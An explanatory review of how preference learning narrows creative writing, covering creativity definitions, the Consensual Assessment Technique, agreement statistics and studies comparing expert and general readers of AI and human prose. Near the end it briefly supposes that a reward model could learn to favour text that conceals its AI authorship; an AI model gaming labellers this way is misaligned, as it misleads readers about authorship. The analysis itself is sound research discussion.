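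Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this kind of pressure directly in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that expressed opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then tested them on questions held back from training. The trained side became more dominant as training continued or the penalty weakened, and the shift carried over to new topics and to answers in the model's own words. In most of these runs, every label favoured the same side, so the runs support the claim that more optimisation narrows a model's output but don't test whether a 55–45 split becomes 88–12.

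Supervised fine-tuning produced the same narrowing in their experiments without a reward or a KL penalty. A model that imitates one-sided examples becomes one-sided, so the p^(1/β) formula can't be the only explanation when a released model lacks variety. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning does not inherently cause collapse and that, depending on the model and data, outputs can even be more varied than the target.

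The theory also assumes that the reward model has learned p exactly, which matters a great deal when the vote is close. A 55–45 split corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.2. If the reward model overestimates the gap by 0.2, the trained model writes A 98 per cent of the time instead of 88. If it underestimates the gap by 0.4, the trained model writes B 88 per cent of the time. Even with 100 independent votes on one pair, the less popular story would come out ahead about 13 per cent of the time, and training data often has one vote per pair. When opinion is nearly even, errors in the reward model may affect which story wins as much as the majority preference does.

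### Majorities as a cure for error

Slocum and colleagues themselves give a good argument for sharpening, which is that it cancels raters' mistakes. Ten raters who independently agree are very unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Suppose everyone would prefer story A on careful reading, but each rater misreads or misclicks one time in five, so the data shows an 80–20 split. A model that reproduced the split would write the worse story for one request in five, while the sharpened model would almost never do so.

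The defence works even when readers sincerely differ in taste, if each reader gets one story and the model knows nothing about the reader. Suppose 55 per cent of readers prefer story A and 45 per cent prefer story B. A model that always writes A satisfies 55 per cent of readers. A model that writes A 55 per cent of the time and B otherwise satisfies only 50.5 per cent (0.55² + 0.45²), because it sometimes gives B to readers who prefer A. With an 80–20 split, the figures are 80 and 68 per cent. A developer who counts only satisfied readers, one story at a time, therefore has no reason to want the model to write the minority's story.

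The less popular story becomes more valuable when a reader asks for ten stories, when thousands of people use the same prompt, or when the same model later has to write for someone whose taste it could have learned. A single comparison doesn't measure that added value. The standard objective also depends only on the share of raters who prefer each story, so it sharpens an 80–20 split by the same amount whether carelessness or taste caused it.

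## Expert panels: judging novelty and value

A preference label records which of two stories a rater chose, but not what the rater was looking for or how much they knew about stories. Psychologists who study creativity faced both problems long before language models. They developed definitions of creative work and a procedure for checking whether a panel's judgments are consistent enough to use.

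### Definitions of creativity

Most of these researchers define a creative work as one that is both new and valuable. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, call the two requirements originality and effectiveness. If the task is to write a story about a bear, five hundred random words meet only the first requirement, and a copy of "Goldilocks" meets only the second.

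The definition is harder to turn into a score. If the random words score 1 for originality and 0 for effectiveness, their average is 0.5, the same as for a story that scores 0.5 on both. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, the random words get √(1 × 0) = 0, and the story still gets 0.5.

The philosopher Margaret Boden added a third requirement, surprise. A bear story that differs from an earlier one only in the colour of the bear's hat is new and may be just as good, but would surprise nobody. This requirement matters for language models because they can produce any number of technically new stories by changing names and colours.

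Boden also distinguished two kinds of novelty. An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, she argues that researchers should concentrate on P-creativity. She compares this to tennis, where we must explain how an ordinary player manages on the municipal courts before we can explain how Wimbledon champions play.

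Both kinds of novelty are hard to check in a language model's output. A story that seems new to the user may closely follow one in the training data, and no judge has read all of that data, so a judge can say only whether a story is new to them. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* criticizes the two-part definition for leaving out the role of this subjective judge.

### Ritchie's criteria applied to five poems

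Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, turned these ideas into 18 criteria that an evaluator can calculate from two human ratings, each from 0 to 1. Typicality measures how far an item is an example of its kind, and quality measures how good an example it is. Judges of JAPE, an early joke generator, had already given similar ratings when they decided whether each output was a joke and how funny it was.

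Judges in this scheme don't rate novelty, because they would compare each item with everything they had ever read. Instead, an item can be novel by having low typicality or by being absent from the "inspiring set", the examples that guided the program's construction.

Suppose a program built from ten published limericks writes five poems, which a panel rates as follows:

| Poem | Typicality | Quality | In the inspiring set? |
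|---|---|---|---|
| A published limerick, copied exactly | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| A new limerick about a bear and a seal | 0.9 | 0.8 | No |
| A new limerick with a feeble last line | 0.9 | 0.3 | No |
| A poem in the form of a tide table | 0.2 | 0.9 | No |
| Beach words in no order | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |

The evaluator chooses the cut-offs. Here, a poem is typical at 0.7 or above, untypical at 0.3 or below, and good if its quality is at least 0.7. Six of the criteria then give these results:

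| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Average typicality | 3.0 / 5 = 0.60 |
| Average quality | 2.9 / 5 = 0.58 |
| Share of typical poems that are good | 2 / 3 = 0.67 |
| Share of good poems that are untypical | 1 / 3 = 0.33 |
| Share of all poems that are new | 4 / 5 = 0.80 |
| Share of all poems that are both new and good | 2 / 5 = 0.40 |

The program satisfies a criterion if the result exceeds a threshold, which the evaluator must also choose. This program satisfies four of the six criteria at a threshold of 0.5 and five at 0.35. Ritchie gives no standard value and acknowledges that choosing one isn't easy.

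Following Boden, Ritchie gives special weight to work that departs from the norms of its genre and is still good, in this case the tide table. The program gets credit for such work only if the judges can recognise quality in an unfamiliar form. Judges with a typicality bias may rate the tide table below 0.7, and the program will then lose the credit.

The criteria also do not measure loss of diversity. Ritchie treats a program's output as a set, so duplicates count once, and none of the 18 criteria compares the results with one another. A program that wrote the tide-table poem 200 times would therefore have one result, and it would be new, untypical and good. The program would score 1 on three of the last four measures, and the other, which concerns typical poems, would not apply.

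Ritchie warned that the exact extent of the inspiring set could be very hard to define when a designer had drawn on a wide range of examples. For a language model, the set would include every poem in the training data. An evaluator could use a smaller set, such as the example answers from supervised fine-tuning, but a poem absent from that set might still be copied from earlier training data.

Colton, who built a mathematical discovery system and an automated painter, argues that evaluators should judge a creative program by how it works as well as by its output. Ritchie replies that people usually judge human artists by their work, without knowing what went on in their heads. Another reason to judge output separately from process is that researchers want to find out which mechanisms produce creative work, and they can't do so if their definition of creativity already favours one mechanism.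 In practice, preference learning follows Ritchie's approach, because raters and reward models assess only the finished text.

Anna Jordanous proposed a more flexible procedure. The evaluator states what creativity means in the domain, derives standards from that statement, and then tests the system against them. Someone evaluating jokes could give surprise more weight than someone evaluating bedtime stories. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) cite the work of Ritchie, Colton and Jordanous among the frameworks for measuring creativity, and observe that such frameworks usually break creativity into parts. The most widely used alternative is to judge creativity as a whole.

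### The Consensual Assessment Technique

The social psychologist Teresa Amabile began developing the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) in the late 1970s. She wanted to know how people's surroundings affect their creativity, but most existing tests treated creativity as a lasting personality trait. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, describe the task she used most. Participants were given coloured paper, cardboard and glue, and had about 15 minutes to make a collage that made them "feel silly". Around ten judges, usually artists or art students, then rated the collages for creativity.

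Amabile kept the idea that a creative product is new and appropriate, but she added a second definition for use in experiments. It counts a product as creative if suitable judges, meaning people who know that kind of work, independently agree that it is. Cseh and Jeffries (2019) quote this definition from her 1982 paper in *A Scattered CAT*.

Judges need enough experience to have formed their own sense of what is creative and what is well made, but they don't need to be distinguished artists. Adults and children from many backgrounds have given highly consistent ratings of collages, whereas a panel on physics would have to be much more specialised. Hennessey and colleagues recommend judges whose expertise at least matches that of the people who made the work. Researchers still debate how much expertise a panel needs, a question Kaufman and Baer (2012) review in *Beyond New and Appropriate*.

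Judges work alone, without training or a rubric from the researcher, so that their agreement reflects their own judgments. If judges confer, a confident member can persuade the others, and if a researcher trains them to look for the same features, high agreement shows only that the training worked. A rubric would replace the experts' idea of creativity with the researcher's. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, notes that judges may not know exactly why a product is creative, and that their agreement is enough without an explanation.

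Three more rules help prevent misleading results. Each judge sees the works in a different random order, because a shared order could make ratings similar regardless of the works themselves. Judges compare the works with one another, not with the field's masterpieces, since an absolute standard would put nearly all amateur work at the bottom of the scale. When a task is new, judges also rate technical skill and, where suitable, aesthetic appeal, so researchers can check that the creativity ratings don't just reflect how well made the works are or how much the judges like them.

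Under the comparative rule, a bear story that scores 4 out of 5 among schoolchildren's stories might score 2 among published ones. Scores from different panels therefore aren't comparable unless the panels judged some of the same works. Bradley–Terry scores from different prompts have the same limitation.

Practice varies more than the rules suggest. Cseh and Jeffries found studies that used from two to 134 judges and rating scales of three to ten points. Some researchers also trained their judges or let them talk to each other. Cseh and Jeffries call for clearer standards, partly because many papers leave out the details readers need to tell whether high agreement among judges is meaningful.

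### How to measure agreement

Two people answering at random will sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two judges decide whether each of 100 stories is original, and they give the same answer for 80. If each judge says yes to half the stories, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, so kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If each says yes to 80 stories, chance would produce 68 per cent agreement (0.8² + 0.2²), and kappa falls to 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

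Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two judges. Weighted kappa suits ratings on a scale because it treats a 7 and an 8 as closer to agreement than a 2 and a 9.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the works. One common version is

ICC = V(works) / (V(works) + V(judges) + V(rest))

where V stands for variance. V(judges) reflects how generous each judge is overall, and V(rest) covers everything else, including differences of taste and careless ratings. If the three variances are 2, 1 and 1, the ICC is 2 / 4 = 0.50. This version measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency and leaves out V(judges), which gives 2 / 3, or 0.67.

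Preference learning only requires judges to rank the stories consistently. A harsh judge and a generous one who rank the stories in the same order will choose the same story from every pair, even if their scores always differ by two points.

Panels can also make up for unreliable individuals by averaging. If r is the reliability of one judge, the reliability of the mean of n judges is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

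This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Amabile originally used with the average correlation between judges as r. Hennessey and colleagues consider a result of 0.70 or more acceptable in most cases. With ten judges, an average correlation of just 0.19 reaches this threshold. Cseh and Jeffries describe a study in which 106 college students rated more than 200 poems with a reliability of 0.94, which fell to 0.53 when the researchers reduced the panel to ten students. A large panel can therefore have high reliability even when pairs of judges agree only weakly.

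Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, provide a worked case with a small panel. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays in Korean. Students had written six of them, and four models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) had written six each. The rubric had 16 items worth 100 points in all. For the organisation of an essay, the reliability of one reader was 0.621, and the formula gives the reliability of the three readers' average:

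3 × 0.621 / (1 + 2 × 0.621) = 0.831

Averaging also raised the reliability of the total score, from 0.605 to 0.821. The two creativity items remained much less reliable, rising only from 0.185 to 0.405 for creative content and from 0.158 to 0.361 for creative expression. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for both items included zero, so the readers may have had no shared view of creativity. If the estimates are taken at face value, a panel would need 11 similar readers to reach a reliability of 0.70 for content and 13 for expression.

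The scoring scale probably contributed to the problem. Under the printed rubric, creative content earned either 0 or 10 points, so readers had little way to record a mild opinion. But they also disagreed about which essays deserved the points. One reader gave Qwen2's essays a higher average for creative content than the students' essays (3.33 against 1.67), while the other two gave the students' essays the highest average of any source.

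These differences had little effect on the total, where the models beat the students by 71.8 points to 53.4. Spelling and suitable register together accounted for 45 per cent of the gap. But on creative content, the students averaged 4.4 out of 10 and the models 1.4. A reward model trained on the totals would get a clear signal about spelling and register, and would often favour essays that the readers found less creative. The study doesn't follow CAT, because the readers had helped to write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models. Thirty essays are also too few for general conclusions about students or models.

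Even a highly reliable average may not match any judge's opinion. If half of a large panel gives a story 9 and the other half gives it 1, the mean is 5, and another large panel from the same population would produce nearly the same mean. Averaging removes differences between judges, whether they come from carelessness or taste.

### Panels on machine writing

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) combines CAT's reliance on experts with the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which grade people's ideas for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Eight creative writing experts proposed 126 ways to measure these qualities in a story. The researchers condensed them into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story avoids clichés.

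Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. They included university teachers of creative writing, literary agents and writers with master's degrees in fiction or poetry. Each group of four stories contained one from the *New Yorker* and one each by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, written from a one-sentence summary of the *New Yorker* story's plot. The models wrote too little, so the researchers had them expand their drafts until each was within 200 words of the original. Three experts judged each group without knowing who had written which story.

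These are the percentages of tests passed, overall and on four of the tests:

| Test | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 tests | 84.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 8.7 | 0.41 |
| Original theme and content | 75.0 | 11.1 | 19.4 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Free of clichés | 91.7 | 19.4 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.40 |
| Original form | 63.9 | 0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| Coherent whole | 91.7 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 0.27 |

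The experts agreed more about originality of theme than about coherence, so the weak agreement on creativity among the Korean readers isn't a general rule. The experts also agreed more on how many tests a story passed than on the individual verdicts, with a correlation of 0.69 between experts for the number passed. Much of that correlation may come from the wide gap between the *New Yorker* stories and the rest. The experts might have agreed less if they had judged only the models' stories, as raters do when they supply preference data.

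The design favoured the human writers in some ways. They were accomplished authors working on plots of their own choosing, while the models wrote from a summary of someone else's plot. The experts also attributed more than 80 per cent of the GPT stories to AI. They guessed after scoring, but if they had recognised the style earlier, their opinion of AI writing could have influenced their answers. And because the experts applied a rubric, they were partly agreeing about how to apply it. These problems make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since the experts preferred the *New Yorker* story to all three others 89 per cent of the time.

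A second panel study from the same year reached a different result. In *A Confederacy of Models*, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) asked language models and creative-writing students for an epic account of single combat between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. They chose the prompt because the models were unlikely to have seen anything like it. Twelve models available by April 2023 wrote five stories each, and five students wrote one each. Ten other creative-writing students, all experienced assessors, scored the stories on ten items worth ten points each. Two of them scored each story without knowing its author.

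GPT-4 came first with an average of 80.2 out of 100, followed by Claude 1.2 with 74.4 and the human writers with 70.1. The humans led only on originality, with 8.0 out of 10 against GPT-4's 7.6 and Claude's 7.1. With ten ratings per source, these differences in originality were not statistically significant. Weighted kappa was 0.48, and the correlation between the two raters' total scores was 0.58.

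The two studies are compatible, since GPT-4 could write better than students and still fall far short of the *New Yorker*. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams think the difference is probably due mainly to the choice of human writers and the plots imposed on the models. Their stories were also much shorter, averaging 379 words compared with about 1,400 in the other study, and three of their ten items rewarded the epic genre, Toole's style and dark humour. GPT-4 outscored the humans by 8.1 to 4.9 on the epic genre, where the humans were weakest.

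Both designs have two limitations for studying preference learning. Neither panel judged a base model, so the results can't show whether preference learning made the writing better or worse. The panels also couldn't notice repetition among a model's responses to the same prompt. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected one story per model for each plot. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams collected five per model from the same prompt, but gave each rater only one of them. GPT-4's scores varied less than those of any other source. Its five stories may have been equally good or much the same, and a rater who had read all five could have told which.

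Models have also changed greatly since 2023. The latest version of *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models had to connect unrelated things by association, analogy or blending, and to invent new concepts from the analogies and blends. Claude Opus 5, for example, linked radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent" and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The 75 people who attempted the same tasks scored below nearly every model.

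This result doesn't overturn the *New Yorker* comparison, because the tasks weren't stories and the participants weren't a panel of expert writers. But it suggests that models are no longer limited by their ability to make unusual connections. Schapiro and colleagues also compared the models' answers with one another and found a lack of variety that a panel judging each invention separately would have missed. One in five of the concepts that models invented for a given item reused at least two properties from another model's invention. Such overlap was 2.3 times as likely between models from the same provider.

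### Consensus and convention

CAT treats agreement among suitable judges as proof of validity. Hennessey and colleagues write that a product that appropriate judges independently call creative "can and must be accepted as such". One objection is that experts often share teachers, favourite books and professional fashions, so their agreement may reflect those shared conventions. If so, a larger panel from the same background would only measure the conventions more precisely.

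Averaging the ratings of more judges reduces the effect of their individual differences, but not the effect of a convention they all share. Suppose the variance in one judge's ratings consists of 1 unit from the merit of the stories, 1 from a shared convention, and 2 from individual differences. The judges agree about the first two, so the reliability of a single judge is 2 / 4, or 0.50. Averaging ten judges shrinks the individual part to 0.2 and raises the reliability to 2 / 2.2, or 0.91. But merit accounts for only 1 / 2.2, or 45 per cent, of the variance in the average, and adding more judges can't raise that share above half.

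An experiment by Hennessey shows that judges can agree even when something other than the work affects their scores. Undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. Hennessey told one group the makers' true ages, told another the reverse, and told a third nothing about age. Agreement was high in all three groups, but both groups that were told ages, true or false, rated the collages as more creative than the third group did.

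The poetry study by Sawicki and colleagues took 90 existing poems and treated the place of publication as ground truth. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, 30 from magazines that pay five to ten dollars a poem, and 30 from a beginners' forum. Two AI models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, judged the poems. The researchers describe their method as inspired by the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) but not a strict example of it, since it used no panel of independent human experts.

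When the models ranked the poems for quality in batches of 15, their rankings correlated with place of publication at up to 0.87 for Claude and 0.82 for GPT-4o. Untrained readers had earlier tended to rank the same poems the other way round. The models could reproduce the editors' sorting, but editors have conventions too, and a model could learn from published poetry what a *Poetry* poem looks like without being able to recognise a good poem of an unfamiliar kind. The models may also have seen some of the poems in training. Consistency between repeated runs doesn't resolve these doubts, because two runs of one model are less independent than the judgments of two experts.

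Defenders of CAT can reply that merit and convention can't be separated as neatly as in the calculation, because a work counts as new only against the conventions of its field. Hennessey and colleagues hold that all judgements of creativity are "relative and bounded by time and place". A later generation may overrule today's experts, but it will apply its own conventions, and its judgements aren't available now. The same researchers report that teachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea agreed well when they rated work by local children. This result is consistent with both sides of the argument, since each group could have been applying its own local convention.

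In the collage studies, ratings of creativity closely followed ratings of novelty but usually had no significant relationship with ratings of technical skill. This is also evidence against the crudest form of the objection, that experts just reward conventional competence. The *New Yorker* study is less reassuring, because experts with similar literary training wrote the tests, applied them and gave high marks to stories from a magazine that such people admire. Their judgments are good evidence about literary fiction of that kind, but weaker evidence about a comic monologue or a fairy tale.

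A developer can use a panel to compare two training methods without defining creativity, as long as the developer claims only that one method does better by that panel's standards. Training on the panel's choices is riskier, because the usual objective strengthens whatever the judges share, including their conventions. One check is to recruit a second panel from a different tradition. If writers of light verse and experimental poets both preferred the poems from one method, the result would be hard to explain by the taste of a single school. If they disagreed about the tide table, the developer would know that a reward model trained on either group's choices would apply that group's taste to every poem it scored.

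## Reader studies: experts and general readers

Expert panels can't show whether ordinary readers want the same things from writing as experts do. This matters to developers because few language model users have trained as writers.

### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison of experts and general readers. The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Chakrabarty also led the *New Yorker* study.

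The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Virginia Woolf or Han Kang. Each writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. The 28 human writers came from leading American creative-writing programmes, and nearly all had completed or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

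In another condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to write the passage from the summary. They excluded the passage that the human writers were recreating from the training data. This method is supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference labels. The fine-tuned models sometimes produced ungrammatical or inconsistent text, so the researchers had the standard GPT-4o correct their output.

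Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt with the same content and didn't know who had written either. Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, and none judged their own work. The researchers also recruited 516 general readers online, all with college degrees, and 19 to 21 of them judged each pair. Both groups chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the original author's style. The two questions together produced 10,920 comparisons.

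### How to read the odds ratios

The paper reports its main results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3 to 1. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here, a ratio above 1 favours the AI text.

These ratios are easy to misread because the analysis counts each comparison twice, once for each excerpt. After fine-tuning, for example, experts chose the AI excerpt as better written 57.8 per cent of the time and the human excerpt 42.2 per cent. The odds of choosing the AI excerpt were 0.578 / 0.422, or 1.37, and the odds for the human one were 0.73. Dividing 1.37 by 0.73 gives the published ratio of 1.87, which is the square of the ordinary odds. Similarly, a ratio of 5.42 might suggest that readers chose the AI text 84 per cent of the time, but they chose it 70 per cent of the time.

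These are the results for writing quality:

| Readers | AI text | Odds ratio | AI text chosen | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| General readers | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

When the models were only prompted, experts and general readers preferred different writers. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, whose excerpts won 19 per cent of comparisons among experts and 62 per cent among general readers. Experts chose Claude's text more often, in 43 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval: 33 to 54 per cent). The overall figure of 27 per cent therefore depends on which models were tested, and all of them are now old.

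After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text. Experts preferred it modestly on quality, with a confidence interval of 52 to 64 per cent. They preferred it much more strongly on style, at 74 per cent, and the figure for general readers was 80 per cent. Readers chose the AI text in more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, although general readers made seven-eighths of those comparisons.

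This result rests on only 30 AI texts, one from each fine-tuned model. GPT-4o corrected those texts, while the human excerpts had no comparable editing. The human writers were imitating someone else for a fee, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI text to what those writers produce in their own voices. Because readers saw one pair at a time, the study can't show whether author-specific fine-tuning restores variety.

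### Similar averages, different agreement

General readers chose the prompted AI text about as often as experts chose the fine-tuned text (57 and 58 per cent), but they agreed with each other much less. A kappa of 0.67 among three experts implies that all three chose the same excerpt in about three-quarters of the pairs. They mostly agreed on which pairs had a better AI excerpt and which had a better human one. With a kappa of 0.08, two general readers would choose the same excerpt about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent by chance. General readers favoured the AI text overall, but they hardly agreed on which AI excerpts were better than the human ones.

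Averaging readers' judgments makes up for much of the inconsistency between them. If we treat kappa as the reliability of a single reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.68 for three experts judging prompted text and 0.62 for 19 general readers. A developer could therefore get almost as consistent a verdict from the 19 general readers as from the three experts, but the two verdicts would often differ.

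### What clichés explain

Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for features of the AI text that put experts off. They ran every excerpt through Pangram, which estimates how likely a text is to be AI-generated. It flagged 97 per cent of the prompted AI excerpts as AI-generated, 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the prompted condition, the predicted chance that an expert would choose an excerpt for quality fell from 69 per cent at a Pangram score of 0.1 to 31 per cent at 0.9. For general readers, it rose from 44 to 56 per cent over the same range.

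To measure clichés, the researchers had an AI model list possible clichés in each excerpt. Two researchers then checked the list separately, and they counted only the phrases they both accepted. The density of clichés correlated strongly with the detector score (0.60). In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship passes through a third factor, clichés accounted for 16.4 per cent of the link between the detector score and experts' choices. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from zero.

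The evidence only partly supports Chakrabarty and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference by removing stylistic quirks such as clichés. Clichés explain about a sixth of the relationship between detector score and preference, and all the features in the analysis together explain about a quarter. Nearly all the prompted AI excerpts scored high on the detector and the human ones low, so any other difference between the two kinds of writing, such as how much the narrator explains, would also be related to the score. After fine-tuning, the detector flagged only one of the 30 excerpts, which leaves too little variation to show what affected preference.

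The experts also gave written reasons for their choices. One passage, in the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, is about a man who comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows and gets a mild response. The prompted GPT-4o's version compared his subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked noodle. All three experts preferred the human version. They objected to the AI version's strained comparisons, and two also complained that its ending spelled out what the reader already knew. All three preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human excerpt, mainly for its more distinctive narrator. But when readers from both groups judged which version sounded more like Tulathimutte, they chose the AI text only 18 per cent of the time.

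### The reasons readers gave

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined such reasons more closely, with the same 28 experts but fewer general readers (131). General readers tended to praise writing that was fluent, well organised or easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they usually called a passage moving or beautiful without saying what made it so. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for general readers, and paid more attention to point of view, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

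Experts and general readers sometimes noticed the same feature in an excerpt but disagreed about whether it was a strength. An expert praised the fine-tuned Tulathimutte passage because its internet slang revealed the narrator's character. A general reader found the passage's conversational style hard to follow and preferred the simpler human version. Another general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences.

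The wording of the question may partly explain these results. Readers judging quality were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, which overlap with what the general readers said they liked. A question about originality or the desire to read on might have produced different winners. Changing the question might also change the labels in preference data.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon decided each pair by majority vote, which makes the preferences look stronger. Individual experts favoured the human writers over the prompted models 73 per cent of the time, but the majority favoured them in 82.7 per cent of pairs. Five general readers judged each pair, and the majority chose the prompted AI text in 56 per cent of pairs. With 150 pairs, that is too close to half to establish a preference. The much larger group in the main study gives better evidence that general readers preferred the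 prompted AI text.

A few weeks later, 21 of the experts gave interviews. They reviewed pairs in which a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to their own writing, and others in which they had preferred AI text to a colleague's. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. Another pointed out that judging short excerpts without context favours whatever seems smoother at first glance. Experts may therefore judge more like general readers when they see only a few hundred words at a time. Some interviewees may also have been looking for reasons to take back choices that embarrassed them.

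### Non-experts who agree

Reliable judgement may not require literary training, despite the low agreement among general readers. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024) obtained high agreement from people who weren't professional writers or critics. They reviewed 95 works on how readers respond to stories and condensed 143 criteria into five: authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. Five undergraduates then rated 97 stories from 1 to 5 on each criterion. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, averaged 0.72.

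The non-experts were unusual because the researchers chose them from 47 applicants, mainly for their interest and experience in literary or psychological analysis, and gave them a practice session to help them understand the criteria. The Consensual Assessment Technique forbids such preparation because it can produce agreement by itself.

The range of stories probably raised agreement too. Their sources ranged from Llama-2-7B, a small and fairly weak model, to GPT-4 and popular writers on Reddit. As with the *New Yorker* panel, a wide range of quality can raise agreement even if the judges are no more careful. Suppose the stories' true scores have a variance of 2 and readers' individual differences add a variance of 1. The intraclass correlation is then 2 / 3, or 0.67. If the same readers judge similar stories whose true scores have a variance of only 0.2, it falls to 0.2 / 1.2, or 0.17.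 The author-style study was more like the second case, since its readers compared two competent versions of the same scene.

GPT-4's stories scored higher than the most upvoted Reddit stories on empathy (3.68 against 2.95) and narrative complexity (3.80 against 2.95). The differences on the other three criteria were not statistically significant. Harel-Canada and colleagues contrast this result with the *New Yorker* study, in which experts strongly preferred the human stories. As possible reasons, they cite their shorter stories and more elaborate prompts, and they suggest that repeatedly expanding drafts may have harmed the models' work in the earlier study. The human stories were also easier to beat, since they were popular Reddit posts rather than *New Yorker* stories. The stories and ratings date from late 2023, so they are weak evidence of how people and models compare now.

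### Beliefs about authorship

The undergraduates also guessed whether a person or a model had written each story. They were right 56 per cent of the time overall but only 27 per cent of the time for GPT-4's stories, which they usually took for human work. The human-written stories seemed slightly more human to them than GPT-4's, but didn't get higher ratings for depth as a result.

Readers may respond differently when they are told who the author is. In an article about research from Cambridge University Press, the Arizona Daily Star (2026) reported that people like AI work if they think a person wrote it. The headline said that people can't tell whether short stories come from AI. The reported preference fits Hennessey's finding that information about the makers' ages changed the scores of collages. The news report is weak evidence for the size of the effect, and the blind comparisons by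 Chakrabarty and colleagues can't measure the effect, although one of their experts described wanting to "always be picking the person".

A preference for human authors would cause fewer problems in ordinary preference data, where labellers usually compare two model-written answers. A general dislike of AI writing lowers their opinion of both, so it largely cancels out. It would affect training if labellers believed a human had written one answer, or if they penalised whichever answer sounded more like AI. In the second case, the reward model could learn to favour text that doesn't reveal that AI wrote it.

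### Error, taste and changing standards

Two readers may disagree because one of them misread a passage, because they have different lasting tastes, or because at least one of them has changed standards since the last time they judged. The best way to separate these causes is to give each reader the same pair again, once soon afterwards and once much later:

| Cause of disagreement | Same choice soon afterwards? | Same choice months later? |
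|---|---|---|
| Misreading or carelessness | Often not | Often not |
| Lasting taste | Usually | Usually |
| Changing standards | Usually | Often not |

Readers who remember their earlier answer may repeat it, so the early test works best when the pair is hidden among many others. Chakrabarty and colleagues report no repeated judgements of this kind.

The results rule out the possibility that general readers had the same taste as the experts and just made more random mistakes. Random mistakes would move their choice of the prompted AI text from the experts' 27 per cent towards 50 per cent, but not past it. General readers chose the AI text 57 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval of about 55 to 59. At least some of them must have used different standards or made mistakes that systematically favoured the AI text. Skimming could have that effect, since smooth prose suffers less from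 a quick reading. The researchers tried to limit skimming by excluding people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, and they required written reasons.

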